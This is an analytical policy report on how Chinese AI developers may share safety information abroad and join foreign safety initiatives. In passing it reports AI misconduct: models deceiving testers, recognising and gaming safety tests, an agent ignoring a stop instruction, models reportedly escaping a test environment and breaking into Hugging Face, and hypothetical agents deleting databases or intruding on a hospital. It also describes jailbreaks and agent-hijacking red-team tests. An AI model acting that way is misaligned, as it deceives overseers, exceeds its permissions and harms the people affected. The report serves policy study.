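It is unclear whether the provisions cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, because jailbreaks exploit what the model learned in training and the provisions were written before chatbots were common. A cautious developer would fix a new jailbreak before describing it to anyone abroad. The provisions clearly cover flaws in the program that runs the model. Chinese officials already track such flaws, and Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) describes an official bulletin on a surge of AI-related flaws over ten days in late March 2026.

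### The duty to report cyber incidents

CAC's incident-reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025. They define an incident as an event that damages networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and negatively affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human error, a flaw or a software defect, according to DLA Piper (2025). The measures apply to anyone who runs a network in mainland China or provides services through one.

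The deadlines for reporting incidents range from one to four hours, according to Stratfor's *China* (2025). Operators of critical infrastructure have the shortest deadline. An ordinary company has four hours to tell its provincial cyberspace office about a sufficiently serious incident, such as a leak of more than 1 million people's personal information. Incidents involving state secrets follow separate rules, as the translation by CBL Translations shows.

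The duty to report cybersecurity incidents predates the reporting measures. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) traces it to the three data laws. In CAC's published answers about the measures, an official described incident reporting as normal international practice and said the United States, the European Union, Australia and India require it.

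Two other sets of rules also require companies to report problems. Under the State Council's network data regulations, a company has 24 hours to report a flaw in its product or service that endangers national security or the public interest. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and tell the authorities.

None of these duties fits AI failures well. If an agent deletes a large customer's database, a software defect has damaged data, and the developer may have only four hours to report it. If a chatbot explains to a user how to grow a pathogen, no network is damaged, so only the content rules might apply. If a model deceives its testers in a laboratory, nothing has been harmed, and the developer probably has no duty to report the deception.

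### Eight items

The answers below assume a commercial developer that handles no state secrets, and a foreign recipient that is a private laboratory unless stated otherwise.

#### A published safety paper

Once a paper is lawfully public, the developer can send it to anyone, because officials cannot classify it and the draft AI export controls exempt it, according to Xinhua. If a paper describes an attack on another company's product, the developer must wait for that company's fix before publishing. If it includes the code of a restricted technology, the developer may first need the near-automatic licence that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has promised for open releases.

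#### A model's test scores

A table showing that a model refused 94% of harmful requests contains no personal information and does not let anyone rebuild the model, so a private laboratory abroad can normally receive it without any approval. The transcripts behind the table may contain personal information if real users wrote the prompts, and sending them abroad may then require approval.

Whether safety information can leave China can depend on who receives it. A developer needs approval to give a foreign law-enforcement body any data stored in China, even a single test score. Scores for an unreleased model are also less clearly legal to share than scores for a public one, because unpublished facts can count as "intelligence" if they concern national security. That risk is remote for ordinary measures, such as how often a model insults people.

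#### A method for making models refuse

A training method is technology, so the export catalogue matters more than the data rules. The current catalogue has no entry for refusal training. The October 2026 draft restricts large models by size, compute or ranking, and a general method for training refusals does not obviously meet any of those criteria. The restriction would apply if the developer sent the method inside a copy of a restricted model.

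The developer still has to file the contract with the commerce authorities, and an engineer needs the employer's consent to share an unpublished method. Publishing the method avoids most of these requirements. A developer loses less by publishing safety methods than by publishing most other technology, since it has little to gain from its rivals' models being dangerous.

#### Logs of attempts to misuse a model

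CAC's transfer rules govern this case, as in the example of the 50,000 conversations. The thresholds are clear, but it is uncertain whether officials would accept a particular dataset as anonymous, and whether a company can lawfully send even a small raw dataset without its users' consent.

Much safety research can avoid the problem by using prompts that the developer's own staff wrote while trying to bypass the model's safeguards, since these contain no user data. Such prompts show how an expert attacks a model, but not what criminals ask for.

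#### Results on dangerous biological or cyber abilities

Whether a developer can share hacking test results abroad depends on how much detail it sends. The 2021 rules do not stop it from reporting that its model completed 30% of the tasks on a public hacking test, because the test uses flaws that the products' makers have already fixed. If the model finds a new flaw in a real product during the test, the developer may tell only the product's maker and has to remove the flaw from anything it sends to a foreign safety institute. If it sends the working attack program, it may be supplying a tool made for attacks, and the draft controls would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code.

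Foreign and Chinese researchers have openly shared security flaws in at least one recent case. In November 2026, researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China published 556 security findings about proposed Chinese encryption standards. They credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 of them, 25 of which they rated critical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory used its own model to find weaknesses in three proposals and notified the designers. But the standards were experimental and the organisers had invited researchers worldwide to attack them, so the case is weak evidence of how flaws in products already in use would be handled.

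Biology has no equivalent of the flaw rules. However, China's dual-use controls cover dangerous pathogens, and the October draft would add more technology related to these pathogens to the export catalogue. A transcript in which a model gives a working laboratory protocol may therefore contain controlled technology, though a score on a multiple-choice test about viruses is probably safe to share.

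For both fields, the broad wording of the secrecy and espionage laws leaves even summary results in some doubt.

#### A report of a serious incident

If one of the reporting duties applies, the developer must first tell Chinese officials. None of those duties forbids the developer from also telling a foreigner, but other rules may, depending on the report's contents.

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into a French hospital's computers through an unknown flaw in an American database program. The company can tell the American maker about the flaw. It can probably tell the hospital that its agent got in and when, and the emergency exemption would let it send the personal details that doctors need to protect patients. It cannot explain the flaw to the hospital before the maker discloses it, because the hospital is a foreign organisation and did not make the product. If French police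 ask for the agent's records, the company needs approval before handing over any stored in China.

A general warning to other laboratories, such as "our agent ignored an instruction to stop", does not appear to break any of these rules. But an official who has just received the company's report may ask the company to say nothing, and few companies would then send the warning.

#### Unreleased weights for a foreign tester

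Giving a tester abroad a copy of a model's weights is a technology export. If the model meets the draft's criteria, the developer must register the export now and will need a licence once the revised catalogue takes effect. The two official review periods add up to 45 working days, about nine weeks, which is too long for a test that must finish before launch.

A joint research project might get the faster licence. Otherwise the developer can keep the weights in China and let the tester query the model online, which is enough to measure refusals and many abilities. A tester who wants to retrain the model or study its internal workings needs more access, and could perhaps get it by working on the developer's machines in China without taking a copy out of the country.

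#### An engineer's visit to a foreign laboratory

Published law does not require an ordinary engineer to get approval for the trip. Press reports suggest that officials require approval for some leading researchers at private companies, so the company should check before accepting. The rules on exports and secrets also apply to the engineer's laptop and conversations.

China has used travel controls before to keep technical findings in the country. In 2017 the police ministry barred Chinese security experts from foreign contests in which hackers reveal flaws for prize money, as Cary and Del Rosso describe. One Beijing company then said it would prioritize a database run by the Ministry of State Security.

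| Item | Main rule | Approval needed | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety paper | Exemptions for public information | None after lawful publication | High |
| Ordinary test scores | None for a private recipient | None; official approval if the recipient enforces the law | Fairly high |
| Refusal method | Export catalogue, trade secrets | Employer's consent and a contract filing; a licence if a restricted model goes with it | Medium |
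| Misuse logs | Personal information and important data rules | CAC assessment, contract or certification; none if the set is small or anonymous and has no important data | High on thresholds, low on anonymity and consent |
| Dangerous cyber or biological results | Flaw rules, export controls, secrecy laws | None clearly needed for summary scores; new flaws may go only to the maker | Low |
| Serious incident report | Incident measures, flaw rules, Article 36 | Report to Chinese officials first if a duty applies; approval before giving data to foreign police or regulators | Low |
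| Unreleased weights | Announcement No. 48 | Registration now if listed; a licence once the catalogue is final | High that it is an export, medium on which models |
| Engineer's visit | Exit rules, informal travel approvals | None in published law for most staff; possibly official permission | High on the law, low on practice |

### What developers have published

Chinese developers publish very few safety scores, whether ordinary or sensitive. This suggests that law is not the main obstacle, because if it were, they would publish ordinary scores freely and withhold only the sensitive ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It matched only 31 of them, or 3.6%, to a published safety result, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*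 (2026). Nine models had results available by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813.

SecurityLab, a Russian cybersecurity outlet, gives more detail from the same study. Results for another 16 models were published after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Of the nine sets of results available at launch, four described how the model behaved and only three covered cyber or biological risks. The results for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper test of those risks. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, 93% of releases had no published results.

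The study counts every release equally. Its total of 857 releases from nine companies must include many small or slightly altered versions that nobody would expect to come with a full safety report. Companies may also have tested their models privately. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* in 2025, months after releasing it. Even so, nine results published by launch is very few for companies that include some of the largest in the industry.

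Export and secrecy law is a poor explanation for most of that silence. The same companies have published weights and detailed technical papers, which reveal far more about their technology than a refusal rate does. Chinese law also doesn't require them to publish safety results. SecurityLab notes that the third version of an official AI safety framework, issued in September 2026, mentions models that deceive evaluators or escape from a closed test environment, but sets no binding thresholds for the strongest models. A company can save time and avoid embarrassment by publishing nothing. Legal caution could explain more of the silence on cyber and biological risks, where the rules are least clear, though results on ordinary behaviour are almost as rare.

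### Testing models without the developer's help

Foreign institutes have filled part of this gap by testing the models themselves. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on its own servers, without using the company's online service. Zhipu had reported no results on cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to attacks that take over an agent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, covered all three.

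The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried took over the model. CAISI added that users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards altogether, so CAISI's results show only how easily people can misuse the model by writing prompts.

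Outside tests can also correct a developer's claims. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI software test. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse in private testing than the company's technical report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, which is a reason for other testers to check its conclusions, and they can do so because the models' weights are public.

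Companies test Chinese models as well. In September 2026, Anthropic's security researchers reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded on some hacking tests that GLM-5.2 had failed completely (quoted in Willison 2026). None of this required a Chinese company to send anything abroad for testing, so the rules on transfers, secrets and travel did not matter.

### What open release leaves out

Open release makes the limits matter less for questions about what a public model can do. It helps much less with questions about how the developer made the model, what the developer has not released, and what has gone wrong in use.

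Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much foreign testing depends on having a model's weights. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. But the testers could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rested on a single benchmark and was therefore less precise than for other models.

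Once a developer releases a model's weights, testers can examine the model thoroughly, but anyone else can download it too, and the developer can't take it back. A warning that arrives three weeks after release, as CAISI's did for GLM-5.2, can help defenders prepare but can't persuade the developer to delay. A warning early enough to do that requires testing the model before release, which brings back the questions about unreleased weights. Developers may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the Chinese government's support for open-weight models might not last.

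Training details are the second gap. A tester who doesn't know what a model was trained on can't be sure whether it solved a problem or remembered the answer. CAISI gets around this partly by writing private tests. Testers also rely on developers to share some knowledge of how to use the model. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a special prompt that Zhipu had published.

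The gap matters more as models learn to recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research laboratory's finding that this ability rose within months from almost nothing in Chinese models to nearly the American level. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. Outsiders who have the weights can read such reasoning and vary the test, but they can't easily work out whether the model had seen similar tests in training, which the developer could tell them.

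Incident records are the hardest safety information to replace, because testing cannot show how often a model has helped with a real crime or what an agent did on a customer's network. Only the developer, its customers and perhaps Chinese officials know that. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving superintelligence. Such a channel could carry a warning that a company would hesitate to send itself, but only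 if the company had told its own government and officials chose to pass it on.

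## How do companies learn whether they may join a foreign safety initiative?

No published rule requires a Chinese AI developer to ask permission before it signs a safety pledge or joins a foreign dialogue. Officials may still have a view on whether it should. Sometimes an official tells the company, but more often it has to guess from public statements by leaders and ministries and from articles in Party journals.

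Private contacts influence companies the most, though they leave the least evidence. Public signals are easier to study but rarely refer to a particular initiative, so a company must decide whether a general statement covers its case.

### Officials who call or visit

The travel warnings of early 2025 show how officials can pass on a policy without publishing it. The warnings reportedly came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, but it is hard to tell who started them because "Beijing" could mean the city government or a central ministry.

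Local officials are well placed to tell companies whether they may join a foreign safety initiative, because they know the companies, handle many of their filings and often subsidise them. They also have a reason to do so, since they would expect some of the blame if a local company embarrassed the central government.

Central agencies sometimes give precise instructions themselves. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The National Development and Reform Commission has also reportedly told developers to refuse American capital. Neither agency published a rule to that effect. No comparable instruction about a safety pledge is publicly known.

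A company can also ask officials whether it may join, but no procedure obliges them to answer. An official who says yes shares the responsibility if the company's participation goes badly and gains little if it goes well, so it is safer to say "not now" or not reply. Some companies may prefer not to ask, because joining after being told "not now" would mean ignoring an official's request.

### Meetings with leaders

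On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping held a symposium in Beijing for the heads of private companies. State television showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among the guests. According to Nover (2025), Xi urged AI leaders to keep a "sense of national duty" as they developed technology. A founder who has heard this from Xi in person will think about how accepting a foreign invitation might look, even though the remark does not forbid foreign cooperation.

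Investors also treated the guest list as a signal. Baidu's shares in Hong Kong fell by about 7% that day after its founder, Robin Li, did not appear in the footage. Baidu suffered no known official penalty afterwards, so investors may have read too much into his absence.

### Party organisations and state shareholders

The Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any company with at least three full Party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. The Party committee in a state-owned company discusses and decides major matters, while the Party organisation in a private company carries out Party policy and guides and supervises the company in obeying the law. A private developer's Party secretary can therefore pass on an official view or report a plan to higher Party bodies, but has no formal veto over the plan.

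ByteDance's experience shows why a company might listen anyway, although the case did not involve foreign contacts. In April 2018 regulators ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke app over vulgar content. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised, among other things, to strengthen Party work inside the company.

Companies can also find out through state shareholders. In 2021 a state-backed investor with links to CAC took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The subsidiary holds licences for the company's Chinese platforms, so this director's influence may not extend to AI research.

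Investors owned by city governments have different interests. State funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in March 2025. A city that wants its investment to succeed internationally might be pleased to see Zhipu at a foreign safety summit, so state ownership alone does not make a company more likely to stay away.

The evidence for both channels is that they give officials a way to influence the company. No public document shows anyone using either channel to decide whether a company could accept an invitation from abroad.

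### Speeches, study sessions and press briefings

The Politburo, the Party's top group of about two dozen leaders, holds regular study sessions with outside experts. State media publish a summary of the leader's remarks but not the full discussion. At the session on AI in April 2025, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor dangers, give early warning and respond to emergencies. A developer could conclude from the summary that safety work had become respectable, but could not learn from it which foreign partners were acceptable.

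The foreign ministry comes closer to answering that question. On 28 September 2026 a foreign reporter said that China had favoured broad multilateral cooperation on AI while the Americans wanted something narrower, and asked whether new talks with the United States meant China was changing its position, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel. China was also willing to continue talks with the United States through the intergovernmental AI dialogue, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. Guo did not mention initiatives run by companies, universities or charities, the kind a developer is most likely to have doubts about.

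Official reactions also depend on what an initiative is for. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. Yet Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A pledge to test models before release therefore fits official language better than a call for a pause.

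State media sometimes carry bolder views without endorsing them. In *Superintelligence development* (February 2026), China Daily published an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who argued for putting safety first with AI that surpasses humans in every respect. The newspaper said the views were not necessarily its own. A company could infer that the subject was open for discussion, but would be rash to treat the interview as permission to sign on to a foreign initiative.

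Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who praises international cooperation on AI *anquan* may be referring to political content or cyberattacks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the one emerging elsewhere.

### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

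On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later.

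The website had published a milder version of the point in July, in a commentary by Zhong Yan, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Zhong wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, called on leading companies worldwide to add guardrails, and blamed America's market-led policy. No country is blamed in the November passage, which appeared in the journal itself.

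Readers disagree about how significant this language is. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that others may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The text is consistent with both readings, since Qing Yuan quotes Xi's speech at that July's World AI Conference at length, but the sentence about human survival is not a quotation from him.

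The essay also doesn't call for slowing down. jacquesthibs found that Chinese developers talk openly about self-improving AI, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

Other parts of the essay matter more than the warning to a company with a foreign invitation. Qing Yuan criticises countries that bypass the UN to form "club-style" groups, and names the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization as the platforms to use. Qing Yuan says countries should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing Yuan does not list testing for dangerous abilities among these subjects, but regrets that distrust between the great powers has held back joint risk assessment.

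Managers can cite Qing Yuan's essay to support joining a foreign project on loss of control, because it mentions the threat to human survival, or to support declining, because it objects to "small circles". Qing Yuan also complains that the many competing platforms leave companies without stable expectations. The essay gives some guidance on safety tools, calling for more open-source sharing of technology for identifying risks and tracing software flaws. Publishing such a tool is therefore politically safer for a developer than signing a foreign pledge.

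### Venues with official backing

A company takes less political risk at an event that the government has already endorsed. The safest is the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi Jinping gave the opening speech in July 2026. Chinese staff can meet foreign counterparts there without needing approval to leave the country.

**The China AI Safety and Development Association** began in February 2025 with an event around the Paris AI summit. It presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network backed by bodies including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Foreign institutes can approach it without choosing one Chinese partner, and a developer that works through it does not have to make the first contact alone. But developers cannot tell from the association's existence whether they may accept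 separate invitations.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China announced in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, supports international work on risk testing, sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. A developer could cite it when asking an official to approve a joint project. The plan grants no exemption from the rules on data, exports or secrets, so the official could agree with the project's aim and still refuse the transfers it requires.

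The World AI Cooperation Organization has the clearest government backing. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. The founding members that Xinhua named are Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, none of which is home to a leading Western laboratory. Because the organisation is intergovernmental, a company would have to take part through its government or through projects the organisation sets up.

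### The US–China talks

A dialogue between the Chinese and American governments, which grew out of trade negotiations, could make contact with American laboratories more acceptable. Economic officials from both countries discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September 2026, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the exchange was part of their economic and trade consultations. The lead negotiators were Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States.

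On 25 September the White House announced the dialogue and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government wrote "AI" and "in November 2026".

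On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Pre-release testing is one of the subjects on which Chinese developers would most like to know their government's position. If both governments discuss it, a company can more easily justify discussing it too.

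Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

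It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session, which Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting does not mention. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear which Chinese ministry is responsible. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn reported that the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent department" but did not name it. A company that wants guidance about the talks therefore also doesn't know which department to ask.

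The political mood could also change quickly. On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met, the US Commerce Department tightened access to AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. Bessent called some Chinese models "dangerous". Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip curbs among the tests of a fragile détente. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

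The governments' agreement to hold talks is an encouraging sign for developers, but it doesn't give companies permission to talk to each other, and neither government has publicly invited them to. Thorbecke argues that the governments should create direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. Such a channel would resolve much of a developer's uncertainty about whether it may take part, because officials would have approved both the subject and the foreign participants.

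### What a wrong guess could cost

A company that joins an initiative that officials disapprove of may never receive a formal penalty. Officials can instead delay or withhold several things the company needs from them, without mentioning the initiative.

| What the company needs | Who controls it | How officials could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of a public AI service | CAC and its provincial offices | Take longer over the next model |
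| A share listing abroad or in Hong Kong | The securities regulator, which can consult other ministries | Hold up the filing until market conditions worsen |
| State contracts | Government bodies and state-owned companies | Choose another supplier |
| Chips and computing power | Central agencies that influence chip purchases; cities that subsidise computing | Discourage a purchase or withdraw a subsidy |

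The table lists powers that officials hold, and no company is publicly known to have had them used against it for joining a safety initiative. It is an inference that companies fear these powers. The inference is reasonable for chips, because CAC reportedly told companies which product not to buy, and the new American limits on renting chips abroad make Chinese officials' goodwill more valuable.

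Even a small risk can deter a company. Suppose signing a foreign pledge would bring a developer goodwill worth RMB 5 million, but a resulting delay to its next model would cost RMB 500 million. The developer should decline if it thinks the chance of a delay is more than 1%. Its government relations staff could not estimate the chance that precisely, and they would be blamed for a delay but not for declining to sign.

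A company can also err by being too cautious. If officials want Chinese developers to be visible at a Shanghai meeting or in a World AI Cooperation Organization project, a developer that doesn't take part may lose favour with them. This pushes companies towards venues that China sponsors and helps foreign organisers who are willing to hold their events there.

### Central direction or cautious guessing?

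On one account, leaders in Beijing decide which initiatives companies may join and pass the decision down. The reported instructions on chips and American capital support this account, since each reached several companies at about the same time. The travel approvals also support it, since they tightened steadily over eighteen months.

In the other account, the centre sends broad signals, and companies and local officials decide for themselves how cautious to be. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes the related argument that not all Chinese policy comes down from Xi, and that the state constrains and prods companies without fully controlling them. Uneven enforcement also fits this account. *Local detours on a narrow path* cites a 2025 report on AI safety in China that described enforcement by CAC and the science ministry as "campaign-style" and "selective and uneven".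 A company that sees rules enforced in bursts has reason to watch the political mood as closely as the wording of the rules.

If the central government decided each case, developers in Hangzhou, Shanghai and Beijing would usually make the same choice about an initiative and change it at the same time. If companies were guessing what the government would allow, one with nervous managers might decline an invitation that a similar company accepted, and neither would necessarily know which was right.

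The evidence suggests that companies learn what is allowed through a mixture of direct orders and guesswork. Central agencies have reportedly given direct orders about money, chips and travel, which they clearly regard as strategic. No such order about safety initiatives has come to light, so the better working assumption is that companies guess whether they may join. That assumption could be wrong for a prominent case, such as a public commitment sponsored by a foreign government, because officials would have the time and motive to give an instruction.

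### Interviews and reported instructions

An executive who says "the government told us not to go" may be describing a minister's order, a remark by a district official or a decision by the company's own lawyers. Blaming officials is also a polite way to refuse an unwanted invitation. An interviewer can narrow this down by asking who gave the instruction, when, in what words, and what the company had planned to do beforehand, but few executives could answer safely, since an official's request might itself be a work secret.

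Official denials are also weak evidence, because a ministry can truthfully say it issued no ban if a local official only suggested waiting. Anonymous sources in several cities reporting the same wording within a few days would be much stronger evidence of central direction than a detailed account from one company.

A leaked written notice would show what officials said and to whom, but not how many companies obeyed or whether officials would have punished one that did not. Leaks also probably make refusals seem more common than they are, because someone disappointed by a refusal may complain to a journalist, while a company that quietly gets permission has little reason to contact one.

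## Does the record show that politics decides who takes part?

The record from 2023 to late 2026 does not show that the Chinese government decides which AI companies take part in international safety work. It does fit the weaker claim that politics affects where company leaders appear and whose pledges they sign. Companies under the same government have behaved very differently. Zhipu has repeatedly joined foreign initiatives, while DeepSeek is not known to have signed any foreign safety pledge.

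### Who took part

Organisers often publish who came or signed, but seldom whom they invited. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the organisations at the Bletchley Park summit but not their delegates' ranks. A UK government press release of May 2024 names Zhipu among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the voluntary pledge that companies made around the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records one later group of signatories, added on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified them as the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI.

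The table also covers IDAIS, the main expert dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. Their website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists who signed the joint statements.

| Event | Chinese companies invited | Company staff who attended or signed | What the Chinese government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Unknown | None signed | No known role |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Alibaba and Tencent; any others unknown | Alibaba and Tencent, ranks unknown | Sent a vice science minister; signed the declaration |
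| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Unknown | Chief executives of Zhipu and RealAI and ByteDance's head of research signed | Senior officials met the scientists |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Several, names unknown | Zhipu signed the company commitments | Took part on the second day; did not sign the ministerial statement |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Unknown | Zhipu's chief scientist signed | No known role |
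| Additions to the Seoul list, February 2025 | Unknown | MiniMax and 01.AI signed | No known role |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng; others unknown | Liang reportedly declined; others unknown | Sent a vice-premier; signed the declaration |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Unknown | Senior technology executives met the scientists, names unknown | Senior officials met the scientists |
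| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Unknown | No company in the announced delegation | Announced a delegation under a vice science minister; endorsed the declaration |
| IDAIS London, 2026 | Unknown | Academics signed; no company staff known | No known role |
| UN Security Council, New York, September 2026 | DeepSeek and Moonshot | Both expected to speak | Holds a permanent seat on the Council |

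Accounts differ on whether China sent a delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi. Before the summit, NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy* reported that Chen Jiachang, a vice science minister, would lead a delegation of researchers and heads of institutes. Afterwards, Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* wrote that China had sent no delegation because of the Chinese New Year holiday, while TIME called China "all but absent". Some of the announced delegates may have stayed home. The Chinese government did endorse the summit's declaration, as *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* noted.

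If political signals decide who takes part, we should see companies attend the events their government attends. We should also see fewer of them at foreign events after officials warn against travel, and higher-ranking people at events in China than at events abroad.

### Do companies go where the government goes?

The Bletchley summit fits this prediction. The Chinese government sent a vice minister and signed the declaration, and two of the country's largest technology companies attended. But the hosts wanted both the government and the companies there, so each may simply have accepted an invitation.

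The Seoul summit fits the political explanation less well. Michelle Donelan, then the UK science secretary, confirmed that Chinese officials would join the second day, according to Gamestartup (2024). The Chinese government did not sign the ministerial statement, yet Zhipu signed the company pledge on the opening day. If the other Chinese companies stayed out because their government was holding back, Zhipu should have stayed out too.

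The Chinese government sent a more senior official to the Paris summit than it had sent to Bletchley. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing went as Xi Jinping's special representative, according to Dang (*Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit*). China also signed the summit declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). These were clear signals to companies that the government supported taking part, but the founder whom the organisers most wanted to see reportedly declined.

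MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments three days before the Paris summit opened. The approaching summit is a simpler explanation for the timing than the vice-premier's trip, because it could also account for Nvidia and Magic AI, which appeared on the list the same day and don't take direction from the Chinese government.

The government can also be present abroad without companies. According to Zhao's *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, the Chinese speaker on one closed-door panel about AI governance in Paris was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies, also launched in Paris. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. Officials and academics can meet that aim, so the government may have little reason to push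 companies to attend.

### Did attendance fall after the travel warnings?

The Wall Street Journal reported the travel warnings around 1 March 2025. Before that report, Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the IDAIS statement in Venice. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), Tsinghua University's account of the later London dialogue, names Chinese academics but nobody from a Chinese company.

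This decline fits the claim, but it amounts to one person. Tang is also a professor at Tsinghua, so the organisers may have invited him as an academic. No Chinese company employee signed the Oxford statement in 2023 either, and that was well before the reported warnings.

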